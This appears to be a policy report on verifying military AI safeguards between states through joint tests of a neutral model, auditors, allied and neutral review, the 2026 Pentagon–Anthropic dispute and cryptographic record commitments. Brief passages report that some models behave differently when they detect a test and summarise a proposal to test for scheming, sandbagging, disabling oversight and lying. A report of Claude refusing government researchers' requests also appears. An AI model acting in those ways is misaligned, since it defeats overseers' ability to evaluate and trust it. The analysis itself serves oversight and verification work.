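Allies share more with each other than testing a neutral model would require. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, held its first trial of AI and autonomy in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. More than 70 military and civilian staff and contractors took part. The three countries' uncrewed vehicles worked together as a swarm to find and track military targets, and staff retrained the AI models during flight and exchanged them between countries. A trial in South Australia later that year exposed robotic ground vehicles to electronic attack.

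Each government in these trials could see its partners' models fail, so each gained good evidence about systems it might fight beside. The public learned of the trials but not the error rates. Rivals could not copy this arrangement because they want to avoid handing over working models. Allies could still compare their testing on a neutral model before deciding how much to share.

### The mock bomb

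Nuclear inspectors have a harder version of the problem, since a warhead is one of the most secret things a state owns. Between 2007 and 2010, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, looked for ways an outsider could confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described an exercise in June 2009 in which they swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs, and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The bomb was a mock-up with radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium.

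The inspectors could not look inside the containers, so they used a device that measured the radiation and compared it with what Torland had declared. The device showed a green light for a match and a red one otherwise, then deleted the data. The countries designed it together and each built a copy, because the result only persuades people who trust the device. The inspectors used it four times and got a green light each time.

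Rehearsing with a fake bomb exposed many practical faults. Some of the inspectors' seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Either problem would have been more serious in an inspection of a real warhead.

The inspectors were highly confident that the same object had moved through every stage, but they could not confirm that it had been one of Torland's bombs in the first place. The two governments called this the initialisation problem, and a pass-or-fail device for AI would face it too. Two states could jointly build a test program that showed only whether a model met an agreed limit, and a host could run it on a real targeting model without showing the model to anyone. But the inspectors would still need a way to know that the tested model was the one in the weapon.

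For a second exercise in December 2010, the countries moved to a British nuclear weapons site, with Britain as host. The organisers told the hosts to put security first. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) recounts that the inspectors received no building plans and misunderstood the building's purpose, partly because the hosts described it ambiguously. The inspectors left unsure how what they had seen fitted into the dismantling process. By 2014 the device could measure real plutonium and check whether the mix of isotopes passed an agreed threshold, but the countries still regarded it as a research tool.

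An American and British exercise of the same period similarly showed that participants' confidence in such a process "could be easily disrupted", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

### Two explosions in 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment is the best precedent for testing between rivals. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States put off ratifying it because its officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions from a distance. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that American estimates of Soviet tests were too high because they did not properly account for geological differences between the two countries' test sites. If so, the resulting accusations of cheating were wrong.

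The governments also disagreed about how to measure an explosion's power. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a cable placed in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The Soviet Union preferred to use seismic waves. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try the methods on each other's territory, with explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports. Delegations would visit both sites first to plan the work.

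Scientists from both countries measured the first explosion, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second, at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. In a statement on the day of the second test (Reagan Library, 1988), the US government said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. The United States was praising its own method, so the claim proves little by itself. Better evidence came in 1990, when the two governments agreed on a new verification protocol that allowed on-site measurement, and the treaty entered into force.

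The experiment suggests that rivals can settle an argument about methods even when they don't trust each other. AI is harder to measure in one respect, because an explosion's power is a single physical quantity, while a model's failure rate depends on the conditions testers choose. Planted faults partly make up for this by giving both sides a known answer to check their results against. The 1990 protocol also gave each government the right to measure the other's larger real tests on site, but joint tests of a neutral model would not give either state a similar right to test the other's weapons.

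### What a pass shows

A good score is strong evidence that a team can find faults. Suppose the pass mark for Plover is 12 faults out of 20, and finding one fault doesn't change the chance of finding another. A strong team, with a 70% chance of finding each fault, would pass about 89% of the time. A weak team, with a 30% chance, would pass about 0.5% of the time. The strong team is about 170 times as likely to pass, so a pass would raise an outsider's confidence that the team is strong from 50% to above 99%.

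After the test, the two armies would also understand each other's terms better. If one later announced that a drone had met its threshold for mistaken attacks, officials in the other would have some idea of what the first army's testers count as a mistake.

However, a pass provides almost no evidence about whether the state tests its real weapons the same way. A ministry could keep an excellent team for joint exercises and rush its own drones into service untested. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state that uses the procedure on real weapons would pass with probability 0.9, and one that doesn't would pass with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, and a pass raises confidence that the state uses the procedure only from 50% to 53%. The test also provides no evidence about coverage, since it involves none of the state's own systems.

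The weapon may also be harder to test than the neutral model. Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to malware that stays inactive until it leaves a security researcher's test environment. The planted triggers in Plover are a simple version of this, and both teams missed three of the four.

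### Linking the test to real weapons

A fixed written procedure would narrow the gap. The state would write down the steps its testers follow, number the version, use it in the joint test and promise to use it on its weapons. Auditors with access to the files could then confirm that a weapon had been tested with version 4, for example, without releasing any results. If they would confirm this with probability 0.8 when it was true and 0.2 when it was not, their confirmation would raise the outsider's confidence from 53% to 82%.

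Norway and the United Kingdom reached a similar view about inspections. They expected ad hoc visits to be of little value because a cautious host would restrict them too heavily, and thought that only agreed and unambiguous procedures could protect against either side changing its behaviour. A fixed procedure would be inconvenient for an army that improves its tests every few months, but the army could still change the procedure if it reported each new version and repeated the joint test every year or so.

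The choice of testers matters as much as the document. The state should send the staff who test its real weapons, and its auditors could pick them at random from the unit's list. Those staff might still take extra care over the exercise, as medical laboratories could with samples sent to check their accuracy. American rules therefore require laboratories to treat such samples like those of ordinary patients. A military's auditors could go further by putting the neutral model into the normal queue, disguised as a contractor's product, so that the testers don't know which job is the exercise.

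### What the test gives away

Test plans can reveal what a military fears and where it expects to fight. Team A's 5,000 snow scenes would suggest that its military expects a war in the north. Revealing what a team missed is more dangerous, because a rival that knew Team A overlooks hidden triggers would have good reason to try to plant some in the data that A's contractors use for training.

The states could exchange only total scores, or only a pass or fail as with the coloured lights, but then they could not explain the differences between their results, and most of the learning comes from those explanations. They could also leave secret methods out of the exercise, but the procedure they showed would then be weaker than the real one. A better compromise may be for the organiser to give each team its own results row by row and only the total for the other team. Hosts of the mock bomb also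 suggested that a host might agree to requests only in principle until it had seen all of them, because answers that are harmless one by one can become sensitive together.

Good test methods could also help a rival build better weapons, and how much this matters depends on the hazard being tested. Both sides gain if a rival learns to check that a drone breaks off its attack when it loses its radio link, because accidents become less likely. But a rival that learns to find weaknesses against decoys can make its drones harder to fool. The states could therefore agree to test only for accidents, such as attacks outside the permitted area, failures to abort and confusion with protected vehicles. The boundary is blurred, since a program that gets better at recognising ambulances may well get better at recognising tanks.

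Talks can attract one government for the same reason they worry the other. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials interviewed by Chow (2026) argued that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to send people who will say little.

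### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

As of early December 2026, joint testing was not publicly on the agenda of the AI dialogue between the United States and China. The two governments set up the dialogue in September to exchange views on risks and benefits, and also set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In October, experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the governments to create a way to notify each other of incidents, but not to cooperate on technical work. President Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead.

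The closest the governments have come to joint testing was on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a first step towards the protocol above, but Bessent did not mention running tests together, and the models that companies release are mostly civilian.

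Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention testing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

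The two sides could start with a neutral model. An organiser could build a simulated command system and plant faults that let it launch an attack without a person's approval, for example when a message arrives twice or an officer's login expires. Each side would try to find the faults without having to describe its own command system. Both would learn whether the other's testers can recognise the failure the two presidents say they want to prevent.

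## Cleared auditors and allied peer reviewers

After a joint test, someone with access to the secret files still has to confirm that the state uses the same methods on its real weapons. Government watchdogs can do this for the public at home. To persuade allies or rivals, a state may need an attestation, which is a signed statement by someone outside the body being overseen that they have checked a specified claim. The signer could be a private auditor, an ally, a neutral state or the company that supplied the AI.

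### From a claim to a signature

An attestation starts with a claim specific enough to check, unlike "our weapons are under human control". For example, an auditor can check that every autonomous weapon in service on a given date has a signed senior approval or a signed waiver, provided the ministry has first defined "autonomous" and "in service".

The ministry and the auditors then agree on access. The auditors need security clearances, the list of weapons and the approval files. They should fetch the files from the archive themselves, because officials who choose which files to hand over can leave out the bad ones. They match each weapon to an approval, check that the approval came before troops received the weapon, and ask the people who signed it what evidence they had seen. Visiting a few depots would also help, because auditors who only read files would not notice a weapon that is missing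 from the list.

The ministry's security staff will want to edit the statement before its release, so the auditors need the right to refuse to sign if officials delete a qualification, and ideally to announce their refusal.

Finally, a false statement has to carry a penalty. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to the federal government can bring up to five years in prison. But a ministry that wanted the lie is unlikely to ask for a prosecution. Losing future business may be a better deterrent if the lie is likely to come out. Suppose a firm would earn $2 million from the ministry by lying and faces a 5% chance of exposure. Honesty would pay better only if exposure cost the firm more than $40 million ($2 million ÷ 0.05). If a second team repeated some of the checks and raised the chance of exposure to 50%, that threshold would fall to $4 million.

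A finished attestation might read like this invented specimen of 65 words:

> In June 2027 our four cleared auditors compared the ministry's list of fielded autonomous weapons with its approval records. We took the records from the archive ourselves and interviewed the officials who signed them. Every weapon on the list had the senior approval that the published rule requires, or a signed waiver. We did not test any weapon or check that the list was complete.

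| Phrase | What a sceptic learns | What a rival learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "In June 2027" | The auditors did not look at weapons fielded later | Nothing useful |
| "our four cleared auditors" | The team could handle a short list, but not hundreds of files | A rough ceiling on the number of weapons |
| "list of fielded autonomous weapons" | The ministry keeps such a list | The state probably has at least one such weapon in service |
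| "from the archive ourselves" | Officials did not pick the files | Nothing |
| "interviewed the officials" | The auditors did not rely on paper alone | Nothing, unless names leak |
| "or a signed waiver" | Some or all of the weapons may have skipped the review | The state may have fielded something in a hurry |
| "did not test any weapon" | There is no new evidence that the controls work | Nothing |
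| "or check that the list was complete" | There is no new evidence about coverage | Nothing |

The phrase about the list reveals the most. An auditor who signed this text for the Pentagon would come close to confirming that the United States has such weapons, which officials had not confirmed by March 2026. The auditors could instead write "No weapon on the list lacked an approval or a waiver", which would be true even if the list were empty. They would also have to drop the line about interviewing officials, because it implies that someone signed an approval or a waiver.

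The phrase about waivers is the least convincing to a sceptic, because a ministry that had waived every review could still obtain this attestation. The auditors could add the number of waivers, as a broad range if the exact figure is sensitive.

### Private auditors

The Pentagon already relies on private assessors to check how well its suppliers protect sensitive information. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, many contractors must hire an approved firm to check them against 110 security requirements. The certificate lasts three years, and a senior manager has to confirm every year that the company still complies. The assessors must pass a government background investigation, but it does not give them a security clearance because the information is unclassified. The Pentagon was due to start requiring these certificates widely from 10 November 2026.

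Government assessors inspect the approved firms and carry out the highest level of assessment themselves. A defence ministry that copied this division of work might let a private firm check the paperwork of its weapons reviews, but let only government auditors see the test data from its most secret drones.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems, shows how countries can accept the findings of one another's private auditors. A manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About 30 member countries, which do not include China or Russia, accept these certificates, though generally only at the lower levels of scrutiny. Experts from the member countries periodically examine one another's national bodies.

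These certificates can be accurate and still mislead. Windows 2000 received one in 2002, but the evaluators assumed a well-managed network with no hostile users. The following year the Blaster worm spread through computers running it. An attestation about the Wren, the fictional tank-hunting drone, could similarly mislead if the auditors assumed that nobody would jam its radio.

Letting the audited party choose its auditor causes a further problem. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that manufacturers could shop around for a lenient laboratory. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who reported on their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to one group of factories, paid them from a central pool and had engineers repeat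 some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to cut their emissions. The economists changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

A defence ministry has more influence over its auditors than a factory has over its own, because the ministry's government also decides who holds a security clearance. An auditor who loses a clearance may lose all classified work, not just one client. Parliament could reduce this influence by choosing and paying the audit firm, and by requiring an independent review before officials withdraw a clearance during an audit.

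Private firms can report bad results to a ministry if they are properly supervised. They help audit the Pentagon's accounts under the inspector general's oversight, and the department failed every yearly audit from 2018 to 2025. But an accounting failure reveals no weakness in a weapon, so the Pentagon had less reason to suppress these results than it would have to suppress a report on the Wren.

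### Allied reviewers

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits the national authorities that oversee airlines. These audits influenced the civilian AI proposal by Trager and colleagues. ICAO's teams work through a standard list of questions, such as whether the law lets inspectors ground an aircraft, whether the authority has enough trained inspectors, and whether its files show that inspections took place. ICAO publishes a percentage score for each country, and a warning if it finds a serious gap in oversight.

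ICAO gave Thailand such a warning in 2015. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding certain flights. Thailand overhauled its regulator, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The arrangement works partly because other countries can refuse to let aircraft land. It doesn't cover military aircraft, which the treaty behind ICAO excludes.

ICAO also audits how countries protect their airports against attack, but it keeps the detailed reports from the public because a list of weak airports would help terrorists. When a government invites it, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends foreign experts to review how the country protects nuclear material from theft and sabotage. They compare the country's laws and sites with international guidance and give the government a confidential report. The agency usually announces that the mission took place and describes the result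 in general terms. The government decides whether to publish more. Canada, for example, published a version of the report on its 2015 mission.

A defence alliance could combine the two approaches. Reviewers from Norway, Canada and the Netherlands might visit the office that approves autonomous weapons in another NATO member. They could publish a score for the office's procedures, based for example on whether it has enough staff and whether its files contain the required signatures. They would share findings about particular weapons only with the host.

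Allied peer review could build on existing NATO practices. Members have agreements for protecting one another's secrets, and multinational teams have long evaluated the readiness of members' forces. When the alliance sets targets for a member's military capabilities, the others can approve them over its objection. A similar rule would prevent a government from vetoing its own review.

Applying a penalty would be harder. Allies could refuse to operate beside a weapon or host it on their territory if its owner failed the review. But countries that depend on the United States for their defence are unlikely to keep American drones off their bases for long. Allies also sell competing weapons, so a French reviewer could learn about the weaknesses of a competing German drone.

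If the reports are confidential, the announcement of a visit is fairly weak evidence for everyone else. Inviting foreign experts takes some confidence, but a state with poor controls could also do it and keep the findings to itself. The alliance could make the visits more informative by publishing the number of recommendations and returning after two years to report how many the host had carried out. A rival would learn little about any weapon from either number.

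### Neutral reviewers and mixed teams

A rival has reason to discount an attestation signed by the state's ally. The ally may depend on the state for protection or use the same weapons, and it wants the alliance to look responsible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival thinks the ally would sign a true attestation with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.8. If the rival starts 10% confident in the claim, the signature raises its confidence only to 12%.

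Now a second reviewer, whom the rival trusts, also signs. The rival thinks this person would sign a false attestation with probability 0.1 and a true one with probability 0.7, since a cautious outsider may refuse to sign even when nothing is wrong. If the two reviewers judge independently, their signatures together have a likelihood ratio of (0.95 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1), or about 8.3, and the rival's confidence rises to 48%.

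No state will let a rival's officers read its weapons files, so the second reviewer would have to come from a third country. The choice of country can go wrong, as it did after the Korean armistice of 1953. Each side nominated two neutral nations to supervise the truce. The United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. The inspectors repeatedly split along these lines, and their inspections ended in 1956.

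The two sides could instead choose every reviewer together. An organiser might list 12 qualified people, let each side strike out four, and draw two at random from those who remain. The rival would know that the state had not picked its own reviewers, and the state could remove people it suspected of spying. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since it lets a country reject individual inspectors in advance.

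Few suitable people may be available for the list. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, leaving fewer non-aligned countries to draw reviewers from, and many experts in testing military AI have worked for a defence ministry or its contractors. A foreign reviewer would also rarely qualify for the host's clearance. The host could show her an approval form with only the date and signatures visible, but she would have to trust that the form belonged to a real weapon. Cryptographic records may let outsiders check some such claims without relying on a trusted person.

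### What an AI supplier can see

The company that built a military's AI model may know little about how the military uses it. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, illustrates this. Such gaps limit a supplier's value as a witness, even though it knows the model's weaknesses and doesn't belong to the armed forces.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's evidence about its access, which the government did not rebut. According to this evidence, once Anthropic has delivered the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot read users' prompts, or access,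 alter or shut down the model. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The installed model does not change, and Anthropic can only replace it with a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving it. Anthropic does not perform or supervise those tests.

Anthropic could therefore attest to what it delivered, including how it trained the model and which weaknesses it had found. It could not attest that a human approved every strike or even that the Pentagon had kept to the contract. Its usage policy for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the ban. The contract gave it grounds to object to a breach, though it could easily miss one.

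Secrecy rules also limit what a supplier can say. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. Employees who learned of a secret misuse through that work could not lawfully announce it. The company could still discuss its own policy and the reliability of its models, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did.

### What happened when Anthropic objected

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for AI surveillance, and that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of the most advanced commercial models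 in such weapons, so this part of the dispute seems to have been about possible future uses.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two laws.

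Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, not "unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during an operation. He later declared that the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues more generally that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

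That argument has some force, since a commander can't stop a battle to negotiate a contract. But the two limits were known in advance, and the Pentagon could have bought a different model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. He also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic didn't object to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under one of the two laws. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. Lin also doubted that officials had feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security, and on 4 March Michael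 was still emailing Amodei that "we are very close here".

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person", whereas the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority saw a risk in the way Anthropic trains Claude, even if the company cannot change the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers. They found it reasonable to worry that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control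 and Prevention, had used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 act also required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. No decision was publicly known by early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts under the 2018 act, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures.

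The courts disagree about why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin found that it was retaliating for public criticism, while the appeals court's majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. If the majority is right, a supplier may criticise the Pentagon but risks exclusion if it insists on limits in its contract. Without such limits, a supplier would have less to attest to.

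MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials warned that the ruling could discourage companies from setting any safeguards. The warning is plausible, but the officials were supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, and the ruling's effect on other companies is not yet known.

How much a supplier's silence should reassure outsiders depends on whether the supplier could see the military break an agreed limit and would dare to speak up. The table illustrates this with invented figures. It assumes that an outsider starts out 50% confident that the military respects the limits, and that the supplier never complains without cause.

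| Chance that the supplier learns of a breach | Confidence after silence if it would speak up half the time | Confidence after silence if it would speak up one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 51% | 50% |
| 90% | 65% | 52% |

Silence from a company that cannot see prompts is almost worthless as evidence, however the courts finally rule. Better access would help only if the company could also object without losing its business.

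A supplier's complaints also deserve some skepticism, because suppliers compete with each other. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in a rival's Pentagon deal as "safety theater". He may have been right, but his company had just lost its place as a supplier.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Independent test organisations might make better witnesses than suppliers. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposes that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies test for "scheming", in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them. Testers would check whether a model underperforms on purpose, tries to disable its oversight or lies about what it has done. Because such tests can miss a deceptive model, Apollo also wants agencies to test whether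 the surrounding controls would contain one. Agencies would write down the results they expect before testing and compare them with what they find.

Apollo's proposal relies on the government's existing testing offices and does not require an outsider to sign anything. It could still give a cleared auditor specific claims to attest, such as that an agency had fixed its acceptable failure rates before the tests and that the model had met them. Because the rates would stay secret, the auditor would also have to judge whether they were demanding.

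On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The auditor is to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company can apparently choose its own auditor, which risks the leniency that economists found in Gujarat.

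The four commitments do not mention military use, and they bind only the companies, not the Pentagon. An auditor could perhaps examine how a company trained a model for national security customers before delivering it, if the company agreed and the auditor had the necessary clearances. Once the Pentagon had installed a model like Claude Gov, the company could not see how it was used, so its auditor could not either. To learn whether soldiers followed the rules, the auditor would need access to the Pentagon's records, which only the government could grant.

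## Using cryptography to fix records now and check them later

An auditor who reads a ministry's files may not be able to tell whether officials wrote them two years ago or last week. A cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a record's content without revealing it, removes most of that doubt because anyone who later sees the record can tell whether it has changed. A state could publish a code for every approval, test report and waiver on the day officials sign it, and keep the records secret. Later it would show a random sample of the records to an agreed checker, such as a cleared auditor or a neutral reviewer.

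Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed something similar for attacks by remotely operated weapons. The state would keep a full record of each attack, including video of the operator's hands on the controls. A recorder would compute a code from this record and store it with the time of the command to fire. A second recorder, on the weapon, would note when the weapon fired, which should be after the command. Treaty inspectors would collect the codes and could ask for the original record if they suspected no human had ordered the attack. Altmann later suggested that inspectors could also pick attacks at random and wait some months, until the records no longer mattered to the fighting. He thought a trusted intermediary could hold the codes even before a treaty existed.

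### Sealing a record and opening it

The codes come from a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a code to the file, or to find two files with the same code.

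Suppose officials approve the Wren, the invented tank-hunting drone, for fielding on 14 March.

1. They write a record with the weapon's name, the software version, the decision, the signatures and the test report they relied on.
2. A computer adds padding, which is a long random number, to the end of the record.
3. The computer runs the record and the padding through the hash function together.
4. The state publishes the code that day somewhere it cannot edit later, for example by sending it to several foreign governments.
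5. Months later, a source of random numbers that neither side controls picks the entries that the state must open.
6. The state gives the checker those records with their padding. She computes the codes herself, compares them with the published ones, and then investigates whether the records are true.

Adding a random number to a record before hashing it stops a rival from working out the contents by guessing. If the record were a standard form with only a name, a decision and a date, a rival could try 100 likely names, three decisions and every day of the year. A laptop could test all 109,500 combinations against the published hash in about a second, and a match would reveal the record. With a random 256-bit number at the end, the rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values for each combination.

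*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) gives an example in which a nuclear state wants to show that 200 of its 300 missile silos are empty. One secret entry is "Silo D-96*8096460246", where the digits after the asterisk are padding, and its published code begins 9967533a. These strings are short for illustration. A real scheme would need much longer padding, because a modern graphics card can test billions of guesses a second. It would also have to publish all 64 characters of each code, because a state could easily find a second record that matched the first eight.

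Patton and Podvig draw the sample using a number that the University of Chile generates from sources such as earthquake signals and publishes at least once a minute. They divide its first 32 bits by 200 and add one to the remainder to get the number of an entry. Because the state announces the formula and the minute of the draw in advance, neither side can influence the result. The EuroMillions lottery could also supply the number.

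### How many records to open

The arithmetic is the same as for a run of clean weapon trials. If a fraction f of the sealed records is false and the checker opens k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the records are false and she opens 60, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of records that are false | 10 opened | 60 opened | 300 opened |
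| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes a large archive. The odds are slightly better in a small one. If ten records in an archive of 200 were false, opening 60 would find at least one of them about 97% of the time. But a state may have only 14 approvals. If one were false, the checker would have to open seven to have an even chance of finding it, and would then have seen half of the state's programme.

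The arithmetic also assumes that the checker recognises every false record she opens. If 5% of the records are false and she recognises only half of the false ones she opens, opening 60 records will catch the falsification about 78% of the time. If she recognises one in ten, it will do so about 26% of the time. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds between an honest archive and one with 5% false records. If a perfect checker opened 60 records and found nothing wrong, the outsider would be 96% confident that the archive was honest. If the checker recognised only one false record in ten, the same result would leave the outsider 57% confident. The checker therefore needs something to compare the records with, such as raw test data or interviews with the people who signed them.

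A state will also want the right to withhold a few records that are too sensitive to open, which could ruin the test. If the rules let it withhold three of the 60 sampled records, a state whose records were 5% false could hide every false one in the sample about 65% of the time.

Opening records in layers would be safer. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme that puts the sensitive part of a record in a separate message and includes only that message's code in the outer one. For the Wren, the outer layer could hold the date, the decision and the signatures, and the inner layer the error rates. The checker could see the outer layer of every entry in the sample but the inner layer of only a few.

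### Records that are missing or false

A commitment proves that a record has not changed since the state published the code for it, but not that the record was true at the time. Officials could seal an invented test report as easily as a real one, but they would have to invent it before they knew what they would need to explain. If a Wren hit a bus in June, nobody could write a reassuring report afterwards and pass it off as one from March.

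A dishonest state could seal two contradictory reports and later open whichever one suited it. Philippe and colleagues prevented this in their design for North Korea's nuclear sites by giving each location exactly one entry. North Korea would have to seal an entry for each of the 151,200 grid points on their map, even if the entry was empty, although they expected only 100 to 200 sites. Similarly, a military could give each weapon and software version a single numbered place for each type of record.

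The sample cannot include a record that the state never entered. Philippe and colleagues address this with challenges. If the United States suspected a site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the entry for that location. If the entry was empty, inspectors would visit. Weapons can't be listed by fixed location, but a state could stamp each drone with the number of the entry that approved it. A rival who recovered a wrecked Wren could then ask the checker to open that entry. A wreck without a number would be evidence of a weapon outside the system, although the state could blame a forger or say that the number had burned off.

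The method is therefore useful for showing that officials apply a rule to the weapons in the archive, but much less useful for showing that the archive includes every weapon.

### Hiding how many records there are

If a state published a code each time it approved a weapon, a rival could count the codes. A rise from three a month to 40 would suggest that something was about to happen, especially if the rival combined it with budget figures or other releases. The state could instead publish a fixed number of codes every month, using blank records to make up the difference. Blank records would contain random padding, as real ones do, so their codes would look the same.

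Suppose the state publishes 50 codes a month, or 600 a year, of which 144 stand for real records and the rest are blank. If the checker draws 60 from all 600, only about 14 will be real. If 5% of the real records contain false information, her chance of finding one falls from about 95% to 52%, and she would need to open about 250 codes to restore it. She would also learn roughly how many real records there are, and so would everyone else if she published her tally. The state could more efficiently tell her in confidence which codes are blank, so that she could draw only from the others.

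The fixed number also has to be high enough for wartime. If the state normally published 50 codes a month and needed 70 entries, it would have to delay 20 of them or publish extra codes, which a rival would notice.

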